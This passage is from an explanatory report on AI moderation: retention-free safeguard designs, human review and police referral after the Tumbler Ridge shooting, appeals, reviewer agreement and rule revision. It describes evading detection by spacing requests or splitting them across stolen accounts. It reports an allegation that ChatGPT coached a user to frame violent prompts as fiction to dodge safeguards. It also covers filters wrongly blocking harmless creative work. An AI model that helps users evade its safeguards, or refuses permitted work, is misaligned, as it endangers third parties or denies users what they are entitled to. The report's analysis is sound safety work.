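By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed two versions. One keeps zero data retention and requires the customer to provide storage. In the other, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the encrypted exchanges itself and allows human review only when the law requires it. Despite the similar name, Private Retention is not zero data retention, and OpenAI reserves the right to offer a customer certain models only under Private Retention.

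Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. Eligible organisations can use it on Anthropic's platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Anthropic now calls its older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and offers the Fable and Mythos models under it only with express permission. Customers who want these models therefore usually have to accept either 30-day retention or the new system.

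### If the customer is the attacker

Sending the alert to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen password or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. If the customer is planning the attack, it learns from the alert that it has been detected. It also controls the storage, so it could delete the records. OpenAI forbids customers to set their storage to delete records early, and should at least be able to tell from its index that a record is missing, but by then the evidence may be gone.

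OpenAI can partly address this problem because it also learns the category and severity of each alert and can take action. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep exchanges that its classifiers flag and have people read them. However, OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a customer who is misusing the service time to move elsewhere.

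Anthropic's September announcement lets the customer decide how to respond to alerts and doesn't specify what Anthropic would do if a customer ignored them. Anthropic usefully limits the system to eligible organisations and still screens individual requests. However, the announcement's case for the design is much more convincing for a bank whose password has been stolen than for a customer who is dishonest.

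### Attacks spread over time or across customers

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the length of its rolling window or argue that 30 days was the right retention period. If the window were 30 days, an attacker who knew this could send one request every 31 days so that no two fell within the same window. But 200 requests would then take about 17 years, so even a fairly short window seriously hinders an attack that needs many requests.

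An attacker could finish much sooner by dividing the work among several customers' accounts. With passwords stolen from five companies, they could leave a fifth of the evidence in each company's storage. A provider that holds all the records can compare them. Software that analyses each customer's records separately may miss the connection, and no customer can make up for this because none can see the others' records.

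### Whether customers can check the privacy promise

Encryption protects stored exchanges, but the software has to decrypt them to analyse them, so the customer must trust that it passes on only the alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observed in August that outsiders could not yet check OpenAI's claim that it traces patterns without anyone at the company reading the content. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part.

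In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, proposes methods including remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware produces evidence of which program it is running. A customer can then compare that program with a version experts have inspected. Tetali acknowledges that software updates, appeals and incidents remain difficult. An update, for example, replaces the program the customer checked. A technical paper describes how the system should work, but a customer would need attestation or an outside inspection to know that the running system matches it.

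### Who will review the alerts

The consequence for security teams, according to Help Net Security, is that "the alert queue is now yours to staff." A company that received 20 alerts a week, each taking half an hour to investigate, would need ten hours of skilled work a week. A large bank could handle that easily, but a start-up might have nobody to do it. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, so it may suit small companies less well.

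Anthropic lets customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. A small company could apparently store its own data and leave human review to Anthropic, whose reviewers could then read flagged exchanges. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays for cloud storage. Customers who choose the full zero-retention version also lose some features, such as batch processing, which runs large jobs in the background.

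A provider that cannot read flagged exchanges also learns less about its own mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that human review helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. If a bank's staff dismiss 90 of 100 alerts, Anthropic won't know that most were wrong unless the bank reports it, and it has promised not to train its classifiers on the bank's data. OpenAI's customers can share exchanges when they appeal, but they will mostly appeal alerts that caused them trouble, so OpenAI won't learn from these appeals about attacks its software missed. Both companies can still learn from traffic they retain, such as consumer conversations, though a bank's work probably looks rather different. Customers could help without revealing any content by telling the provider whether each alert was correct.

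## Human review, police referral and appeals

When a provider can read flagged exchanges, its own reviewers work out what each flag means. Suppose a classifier flags the message "He won't live past Friday." The sender might be a playwright drafting a radio play, a daughter asking about her dying father, or a man trying to find out where his ex-wife's new partner parks. A classifier that scores only the message can't distinguish these cases, but a reviewer who reads the whole conversation can clear the playwright and the daughter and look more closely at the man.

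OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process for ChatGPT. Trained reviewers examine the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke a rule, or pass the case on for a more detailed investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI contacts the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but most bans for violence involve only the company and the user.

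Instead of banning a user, a company can issue a warning, which is often enough for someone who misunderstood the rules, or take the stronger step of a temporary suspension. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI may pause an account if ChatGPT has ended several conversations with the user because they seemed fixated on violence.

### Breaking a rule and being dangerous

Whether a user broke a rule and whether anyone is in danger are separate questions, and the answers often differ:

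| | Little sign of danger | Someone may get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | A bored teenager asks how to make a pipe bomb: warning or ban | A user plans an attack on a named colleague: ban and report |
| Breaks no rule | A novelist writes a murder scene: no action | A user writes that her brother has taken a rifle to his old office: report, no ban |

If a company reported only people who broke its rules, it would do nothing about the brother. Reporting everyone who broke them would also send the police to many bored teenagers.

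The two decisions also need separate thresholds because the mistakes have different costs. A wrongful ban takes away a useful tool, and the company can reverse it. A wrongful report can bring armed police to an innocent person's home, but a missed one can cost lives. In principle, reporting is worthwhile if

p × e × B > (1 − p) × C

A company should report a user to the police when p × e × B > C, where p is the probability that the user will attack someone, e is the chance that a report would prevent the attack, B is the harm the attack would do, and C is the harm of a false report. If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false report and a report has a 10% chance of preventing it, the company should report anyone whose probability of attacking is above about 0.1%. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but the threshold for reporting could reasonably be far below 50%. By contrast, a company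 that banned everyone with a 0.1% chance of having broken a rule would ban almost everyone it flagged.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before taking her own life. Eleven days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

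O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police because it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for referral required.

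The decision was controversial inside the company. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees thought the conversations pointed to a real attack and urged the company to alert the Canadian police.

The shooter later used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then shared the account with the police.

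According to O'Leary, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A case can now qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary states that OpenAI would report the June account under the new criteria. The letter came 16 days after the shooting, so the new criteria were apparently in place before the attack. OpenAI may therefore have had months in which reviewing old cases under those criteria would have led it to report this user. The letter does not mention such a review. A company that lowers its referral threshold should review earlier bans that fell just short of the previous threshold.

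### Which steps worked and which failed

Automated detection and the handover to reviewers worked, and the ban enforced OpenAI's rules on that account, but the system for catching repeat offenders failed. Unless such a system works, a ban does little to reduce the danger. It can also leave the company knowing less about the user, who may continue on an account that nobody connects with the old one.

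Recognising a banned user who returns is difficult because a new email address takes only minutes to set up. A company has to compare other details, such as a phone number, payment card or device. A strict match on the phone number misses anyone who buys a new SIM card, while a loose match on the home internet connection could ban someone else in the household. One solution is for a reviewer to check loose matches, at least for people banned over violence.

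It is harder to explain why OpenAI did not contact the police, because the parties disagree about what happened. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In a complaint of 8 December, the educational assistant's husband alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved, but neither denial settles whether staff recommended a report.

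The remedy depends on which account is correct. If reviewers applied the criteria correctly and the criteria were too strict, loosening them should solve the problem. If reviewers wanted to call the police and managers overruled them, the company also needs a rule about who makes the final decision and a record of the reasons whenever someone overrules a reviewer.

The husband's complaint also alleges that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent prompts as fiction to avoid safeguards. OpenAI replied in a court filing that the model had declined more than 1,800 prompts and had urged her in over 500 messages to seek professional help. These figures are a reasonable defence of the model's training, but they also suggest a missed warning, because hundreds of refusals on one account are a good reason for a person to review it. EconoTimes doesn't break the figures down by account, so it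 isn't clear how many of the refusals came after the ban.

British Columbia argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack. A report would have given the police a chance to intervene, but whether they could have prevented the attack depends on what they would have found and what they could lawfully have done about it eight months beforehand.

### The consequences for OpenAI

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team within two weeks of the shooting. The company promised them a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that Altman apologised to the town in April, and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

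The family of a badly injured girl had by then sued OpenAI for negligence. The case grew to 37 claims after thirty more plaintiffs joined, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general answered that OpenAI was in the United States when it decided not to report. In its own lawsuit, the province seeks damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

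OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's conversations. In early December a judge ordered their release, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported. The ruling covers most of the exchanges but allows redaction of specific guidance on weapons and explosives. Outsiders may be able to judge whether the June conversations looked like planning, though they will know things the reviewers did not. The court has not ruled on liability, and a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is due on 11 February 2027.

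The chambers of commerce of Tumbler Ridge and nearby Prince George called for a ban on AI tools for children under 16. The ban would not have affected the shooter, who was at least 17 when OpenAI banned her. Giansante argues instead for a legal duty to report. Canadian banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, and health professionals must act on serious threats by patients, but as of May no comparable law covered AI companies.

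### How readily a company should call the police

In Florida, a referral from OpenAI led to an arrest and a guilty plea. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today, describes a 25-year-old man who began confiding in ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026 and later threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend and then kill himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, and deputies arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. The police did not have to rely on the chats alone, because the woman had kept many of the harassing messages he sent her.

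The file that reached the sheriff's office contained the man's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. The meaning was clear enough without them, but in another case the replies might show that a threat was part of a role play. A company that reports someone should therefore send the whole exchange.

A low threshold means reporting many people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict threshold leads to reports on four of the ten and on 200 harmless people. A looser one leads to reports on eight of the ten and on 5,000 harmless people. Each additional attacker reported costs 1,200 additional false alarms. At half a day of police work for each, that is 600 working days, which might be worth it to stop a massacre but would leave officers less time for every other case.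 (All these figures are invented, but attackers are so rare that any realistic ones would show a similar pattern.)

Even a careful reviewer can be wrong about a threat, and some companies report threats they doubt. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* reports that Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with Claude, and the company handed over identifying information even when its own security staff doubted that the threat was credible. An employer has good reason to be cautious when its employees' lives may be at risk, but strangers whom users threaten deserve the same caution, and a user who was only venting is equally innocent whether the threat was against an employee or a stranger.

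Human review and police referral also affect the privacy of users whom the company never reports. People who know that staff may read their conversations and call the police may write less freely, including those who badly need to talk. OpenAI recognises this problem in cases of self-harm. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to professional help and that OpenAI does not contact the police about them, although it treats threats to other people differently.

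That distinction becomes difficult when someone is both suicidal and violent, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter and the man in Florida apparently were. A user frightened by thoughts of hurting a parent might stop mentioning them to a chatbot that would have urged treatment. There is little evidence on how often that happens. This risk justifies distinguishing users who fear such thoughts from those who are making plans, but it is a weak reason not to report the plans.

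A specialised body between the company and the police would make a low threshold for referral much easier to accept. In the United States, NCMEC already reviews companies' reports of child abuse material before passing them on to the police. Giansante writes that Canada's AI minister and Altman discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether to notify the police. This would work like a cascade, in which the company refers many conversations and the experts dismiss most of them before they reach the police. More strangers would also read private conversations, so the body would need strict limits on what it could keep.

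### What the referral numbers leave out

OpenAI reported on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) objects that OpenAI gave no baseline. Without figures for earlier quarters, readers cannot tell whether the looser criteria increased referrals. The total also doesn't show how many accounts reviewers examined or what the police found. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers judged well and mostly referred people with real plans, or whether the referrals frightened many innocent people.

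OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child abuse reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. The quarterly average is over 300 times the number of referrals in the third quarter. The comparison is loose because child abuse reports are mandatory and an image can itself be evidence of a crime, whereas assessing a threat requires a prediction. OpenAI may also file several reports about one user or item, according to its report for early 2025.

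The transparency page also lists 28 emergency requests that governments sent to OpenAI, but it has no count of OpenAI's violence referrals to the police. Constantin reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, in early 2027. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* had complained in the spring that OpenAI gave few details of how its system for mitigating violence worked, while accepting that sharing information with the police raises privacy concerns. The most useful addition would be the share of referrals that the police considered serious, which OpenAI could publish without identifying anyone.

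### The reviewers' task

Reviewers often disagree about borderline cases, and a high overall agreement rate can hide this. Suppose two people independently assess the same 1,000 flagged conversations. Each considers 50 of them dangerous, but they agree on only 20 of those. They also agree that 920 are harmless, so they agree on 94% of all conversations, even though they disagree about 60 of the 80 that at least one of them considers dangerous.

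Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned the same number of each label at random. In the example, c is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, so kappa is about 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With one reviewer per case, the outcome for most of those 80 users depends on which reviewer opens the file. A second reading of every case the first reviewer finds doubtful would help, though not with cases the first reviewer confidently dismisses.

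A more precise classifier greatly reduces the number of reviewers needed but exposes each of them to more violations. The check in the earlier example flagged 10,940 exchanges a day, of which 950 broke a rule. At two minutes each, reading them all takes about 46 people working eight-hour days, and each person sees about 21 violations a day. The stricter setting produces 1,799 flags a day, including 800 violations. Seven or eight people can review those, but each sees more than 100 violations a day.

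Moderation work can do lasting harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. A chatbot company's reviewers read long private conversations as well as viewing images, which may be distressing in a different way, especially if someone they decided not to report later kills people. In its April post, OpenAI describes its reviewers' training and the limits on their access to user data, but not how many reviewers it has, how often they disagree or what support they get.

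Some protections for reviewers are inexpensive. The software can blur images or show them in grey until the reviewer needs the detail, and a company can limit the hours anyone spends on the worst categories. Written summaries also reduce exposure, but they can easily omit the context that reviewers are there to judge. Under the stricter setting, a company can reduce each reviewer's exposure by employing more reviewers than the queue requires.

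### People wrongly blocked or banned

Gao and colleagues, who compared the policies of 14 generative AI tools, also analysed more than a thousand public Reddit posts about moderation. According to the University of Chicago, users generally reported that the tools were good at blocking plainly malicious content. They complained mostly about blocks on harmless creative work. Fiction writers could not include violence in historical or fantasy stories, and artists ran into blocks over ambiguous words. One user described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it".

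Users also found that identical requests could have different outcomes. This is partly because companies check the output, and the same prompt can produce one picture that breaks a rule and another that does not. Some users thought the result depended on the account, which is also possible if a company restricts accounts with a history of violations.

The explanations were often generic, with little about what had gone wrong or how to fix it. Few of the 14 policies explained how to appeal, and appeals, where they existed, could be extremely slow. People post on Reddit mostly when something annoys them, so the posts are good evidence of what kinds of mistakes occur, but not of how often.

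The researchers recommend useful feedback on each decision, warnings instead of blocks where possible, and more openness about the rules, including lists of banned terms. Feedback is the most valuable of these because an illustrator who learns that a filter flagged nudity can add clothes, instead of having to guess what to change from a message saying only that the request "may violate our policies". Publishing the word lists seems less wise, since it would also show people seeking forbidden images which words to avoid.

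OpenAI promises less than this. Its *Transparency and content moderation* states that it "may" notify a user of the details and reasons when it takes action. A user can appeal by email or through the support service, and OpenAI reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by submitting manifestly unfounded notices. A wrongly banned user who received no reasons has little to base an appeal on, and might reasonably worry that a weak one would be treated as misuse.

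### What appeals show about mistakes

Appeals on social media succeed often enough to suggest that wrongful decisions are common. The European Commission reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2025) that it ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of its over 1,500 decisions on disputes with social media platforms.

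Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 300 of the wrongly banned users and 700 of the correctly banned users appeal, a perfect appeals process reverses the ban in 30% of appeals, although only 10% of all bans were wrong. The other 700 wrongly banned users stay banned because they never appealed.

Chatbot users have fewer ways to appeal than social media users. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists no chatbots among the services the centre covers, which are Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. A user banned from ChatGPT can ask OpenAI to review the ban but cannot take the dispute to the centre.

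Appeals are even less informative about individual blocked prompts. Someone who loses an account with two years of work in it has a strong reason to appeal, but someone whose request for a battle scene is blocked will usually rephrase it, try another tool or give up. A company has to review a random sample of blocked prompts to find out how often its filters block them wrongly.

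## Turning audit findings into changed rules

An audit or a successful appeal can show that a decision was wrong without showing why. The company needs to know the reason before it changes anything, because a better classifier can't fix a policy that overlooks the harm, and a new rule won't help if reviewers already misapply the old one.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Typical sign | Remedy |
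|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | Trained reviewers disagree about the same exchange | Rewrite the rule and add borderline examples |
| Missing rule | Reviewers agree that the policy allows something its authors would forbid | Write a rule |
| Sound rule, badly applied | Experts see a clear violation, but the classifier gives it a low score | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Badly placed threshold | Many violations score just below the threshold, with few acceptable items among them | Move the threshold |
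| Feature that invites harm | Harm continues even when every check works as intended | Change or remove the feature |

Comparing reviewers with each other and with experts helps to tell the first three faults apart. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform does this. If reviewers often disagree with each other, as measured by Cohen's kappa, Pinterest suspects an ambiguous rule or poor training. If they agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misreading and need retraining on that point.

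Low agreement among reviewers can result from an ambiguous rule or from poor training. One way to find out which is to have the people who wrote the policy label the same items independently. If they disagree too, more training for the reviewers is unlikely to help.

Some faults have little to do with the content, such as when ChatGPT asked for an App Store rating during a conversation about disordered eating. The obvious fix is to stop the app from asking at such moments, which no content rule would do.

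### Nine scam scripts

In the earlier audit example, reviewers read 2,000 of the day's 9,930 top-scoring exchanges and found 12 violations. Suppose nine of the 12 are scripts for the same scam, in which the sender pretends to be an arrested grandchild who needs money. The policy bans fraud in general, but its only detailed rule covers messages that claim to come from a real bank or company. The reviewers disagree about the nine scripts, as do the policy's authors, so the company needs a clearer rule.

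Moving the threshold would be a poor substitute. Blocking the entire top-scoring group would stop about 60 violations a day, but it would also block 9,870 acceptable exchanges, about 165 for each violation.

The company drafts a rule against messages in which the sender pretends to be a relative who urgently needs money. A policy-reading model that applies the draft catches eight of the nine scripts but misses one that asks for gift card codes instead of money.

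### Testing the draft on a fixed set

The next step is to test the draft on a fixed set of items that experts have already labelled. Pinterest's experts first relabel such a set under the new policy. Comparing the old and new labels shows what the change would do before anyone enforces it. If the scam rule turned 30 items from acceptable into violations, and 10 of those were scenes from novels, the company would know it had to exempt fiction. Pinterest then judges its reviewers and models only against the new labels.

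Suppose the set contains 2,000 acceptable exchanges and the draft rule flags one of them. At that rate, 0.05%, it would wrongly flag about 500 of the acceptable exchanges the application delivers each day. But because this estimate rests on a single wrongful flag, the true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to nearly 2,800 a day. The detection rate is also uncertain. Catching eight out of nine scripts is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 52% to almost 100%, and the company wrote the rule with those nine scripts in view. It needs to test the rule on scripts the rule's authors have not read.

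### What the company must know to decide

The company has to estimate how common the scam is. From the nine scripts in the sample, it can estimate about 45 a day in the top-scoring group, with a plausible range of 20 to 85. There may be more among the low-scoring exchanges, where the audit found no violations but checked only 2,000 of 983,070.

It also has to compare the harm of a scam script with that of a wrongful block. Automatic blocking is worthwhile if

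v × d × H > w × C

Here v is the number of scripts a day, d is the rule's detection rate, H is the harm that blocking a script prevents, w is the number of wrongful blocks a day, and C is the harm of one wrongful block. With 45 scripts, a detection rate of 8/9 and 500 wrongful blocks, blocking is worthwhile if blocking a script prevents more than 12.5 times as much harm as a wrongful block causes. If there are only 20 scripts a day and the rule catches half of them, the threshold rises to 50 times.

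A script that could cost a grandmother her savings may well pass either test, but the company should find out whom it would be blocking. If most of the 500 are students who really are asking their grandparents for rent money, it could exempt messages that users send in their own name, although a scammer can also claim to be the grandson.

The company could also make the draft rule the first stage of a cascade. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the violations and clears 90% of the acceptable exchanges:

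| Option | Violations stopped a day | Acceptable exchanges blocked a day | Wrongful blocks per violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Block the top-scoring 1% | 60 | 9,870 | 165 |
| Draft rule alone | 40 | 500 | 12.5 |
| Draft rule, then second check | 36 | 50 | 1.4 |

The second check would examine only about 540 exchanges a day, so even a slow model would be practical. The last option is clearly the best if those rates hold in live traffic.

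### A silent trial, then a gradual release

Before enforcing the rule, the company can test it in a shadow deployment, logging the rule's verdicts on live traffic without acting on them, as Anthropic did with its cascade.

Anthropic's tests also show why a fixed set of conversations cannot replace live traffic for measuring refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. In an application with a million exchanges a day, the second system would refuse 380 a day instead of the expected 1,000.

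A week-long trial of the scam rule would produce about 3,780 flags. If reviewers read a random 400 of them and found 30 real scripts, precision would be 7.5%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. During that week, about 280 scripts that the rule could have stopped would reach users. Waiting a week may be acceptable for this scam, but for instructions on making a weapon it would be better to block first and measure afterwards.

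A silent trial can't show how people react to being blocked, so the company might next enforce the rule for a random 10% of accounts. It could expect to stop four scripts and wrongly block 50 exchanges a day. It could then compare how often users with and without the rule rephrase, complain or leave. It should assign whole accounts rather than single exchanges, because otherwise a blocked scammer could resend the prompt until it landed in the group without the rule.

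After full release, the company repeats the audit. If the draft rule works as expected, a new sample of 2,000 top-scoring exchanges should contain about one scam script instead of nine. A fall that large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. A fall from nine to five would be much weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about a fifth of the time. Some fall is likely even if the rule has no effect, because the company wrote it after an unusually striking sample.

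The measuring tool must also stay the same. Pinterest now estimates prevalence with a language model instead of the majority verdict of three people, which cut costs more than thirtyfold. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), Pinterest uses the model for a policy only if its results are close enough to the human ones. Tian and colleagues report that Pinterest also tests the model on newly labelled content to see whether it copes with new trends, and reruns it on an old set to detect technical changes. If the result on the old set changes, a measured fall in violations may be due to a change in the software.

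### Choosing which examples to label

If the classifier is at fault, it needs new labelled examples, but a random sample will contain few examples of rare harms. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) reported that only 0.04% of sampled prompts to OpenAI's models involved self-harm. At that rate, 2,000 random prompts would contain, on average, less than one about self-harm.

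Active learning means choosing for labelling the items that are likely to improve the classifier most. The idea dates back to at least the 1990s, and Markov and colleagues made it part of OpenAI's moderation. They had the current classifier score a large random batch of traffic, then selected some items at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5. The last group is useful because the classifier is least certain about it, whereas a label for an item that scores 0.99 usually confirms what the classifier has already learned. The random items keep part of the training data similar to ordinary traffic.

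The test of active learning started with 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 items from live traffic in each of three rounds. About 40% of the items chosen by active learning broke a rule, compared with 3.4% of random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the chosen items and 0.03% of the random ones, so a round of 2,000 labels would contain about 13 threats instead of fewer than one. After three rounds, the classifier trained on the chosen items had improved more in every category than one trained on random items.

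New labels help only if they are correct. To find mistakes, Markov and colleagues split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. They then audited a random sample of the items where the classifier's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the items where the two differed.

### Active learning when labels are cheap

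Language models now make it affordable to label everything, which weakens the case for active learning. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) trained classifiers to recognise hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Labelling about 26,000 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. The classifiers trained on the GPT-5.2 labels did better. None of the four active learning methods tested reliably beat random selection.

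This is consistent with OpenAI's result. A language model had already removed comments that were not about immigration, and GPT-5.2 labelled 22% of the rest as hostile, so random selection found plenty of examples. In the 2022 experiment, most of the benefit probably came from finding rare examples, which a company looking for nine scam scripts in a million exchanges still has to do.

People still had to judge the results. Hakimi and colleagues tested every classifier on comments that several people had labelled, and an independent expert agreed with the majority label on 88% of a sample. If the same language model had supplied both the training labels and the test labels, its mistakes would have counted as correct answers.

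*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a summary of research at Google, describes a way to use models to choose which cases experts should label. A language model labels a large pool of examples, and software finds clusters where its positive and negative labels overlap. Experts label only those confusing cases, and the process repeats. Google reported that this could cut the training data needed by a factor of up to 10,000.

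Disagreement can improve the rules as well as the classifier. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which six language models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, using an early draft of the labelling rules. Experts then labelled cases on which the models disagreed and explained their choices, and a language model used their labels and explanations to rewrite the rules. With the new rules, the models matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for rules that experts had revised over six months. Two automatic methods without expert input produced rules that worked worse than the early draft.

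Tutoring is very different from moderation, but the method would suit the scam example well. The company could have several models apply the draft rule and send experts the messages on which the models disagree. This would miss messages that all the models misclassify in the same way, so the experts should also label a random sample.

### How wording changes the verdicts

When a model reads the policy directly, a company can change a rule within minutes. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that retraining is also difficult because relabelling old data after a rule change is often impractical. But a model that reads the policy may also respond differently when someone rewords a rule without meaning to change it.

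Researchers at Spotify rewrote a policy in several styles, keeping its meaning nearly the same, and tested the versions with GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests. Bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and wordy descriptions the lowest. Accuracy was 78.90% when only the punctuation was changed and 78.97% with a concise version, but the model's verdicts on some requests differed between the two.

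Two versions of a prompt can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts on many items. If each is wrong about 21% of the time, they could disagree on as many as 42% of items if their mistakes never overlapped. A company that compared only the totals would conclude that nothing had changed, even if some requests that used to be accepted were now blocked. It should therefore compare the verdicts item by item. Palla and colleagues also recommend logging every edit to the prompt and the reason for it.

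Splitting a question in two can also change how comments are labelled. When Hakimi and colleagues first asked people for a single judgement on whether a comment was anti-immigrant, agreement was poor. It improved considerably when they then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The split also affected GPT-5.2, which labelled 30.2% of comments as hostile when asked one question and 21.8% when asked two. Only its two-question labels produced better classifiers than human labels did.

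### Turning a policy into training data

Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *PAM*, combine a written policy with a fast classifier. Language models generate prompts related to each rule, then responses that follow it and responses that break it. Other models score the responses from 1 to 5, and these scores become the training data for a small filter. Nobody has to label the examples by hand. The researchers compared the filter with gpt-oss-safeguard on four policies, using human labels as the standard:

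| Policy | F1, PAM filter | F1, gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suitable for children under 13 | 63% | 69% |
| Respect for vegan diets | 88% | 77% |
| Regional cultural norms | 54% | 43% |
| Limits on medical advice | 78% | 77% |

The PAM filter took about 0.01 seconds per item, while gpt-oss-safeguard took 1.17. That speed is a large advantage for checking all traffic, but every policy change requires generating new data and retraining the filter. PAM was designed on the assumption that policies seldom change. The filter can also inherit mistakes from the models that score its training data. Its low result on cultural norms suggests that some rules are hard to teach this way.

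A company could use both methods by first enforcing the scam rule with a policy-reading model, editing the rule's wording until the results stabilize, and then training a filter on the final version.

### Keeping a growing policy consistent

A new rule can conflict with an old one. For example, a rule against scam messages contradicts one that allows sample scam messages for fraud awareness courses. IBM's policy tools include software that looks for rules that forbid what another rule permits. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard format that lists what a response may and may not contain, the policy's version and what the application should do. The application can, for instance, respond normally but log the exchange for review, which a company could use to test a rule before enforcing it.

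The tools can also generate test prompts and training examples from a policy. In an IBM review that used the format, five people debated 102 draft policies and a sixth made the final decisions. They ended up with 80, partly because many drafts overlapped and partly because the sixth person thought some risks did not need a rule.

In a second test, lawyers writing a new policy copied the files into Word to edit them. Participants in both tests mostly ignored fields such as the version number, so software should probably fill those in. These small tests suggest that lawyers can use the format, but Baracaldo and colleagues report no detection or false-positive rates for the resulting checks.

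### Changing the precedents

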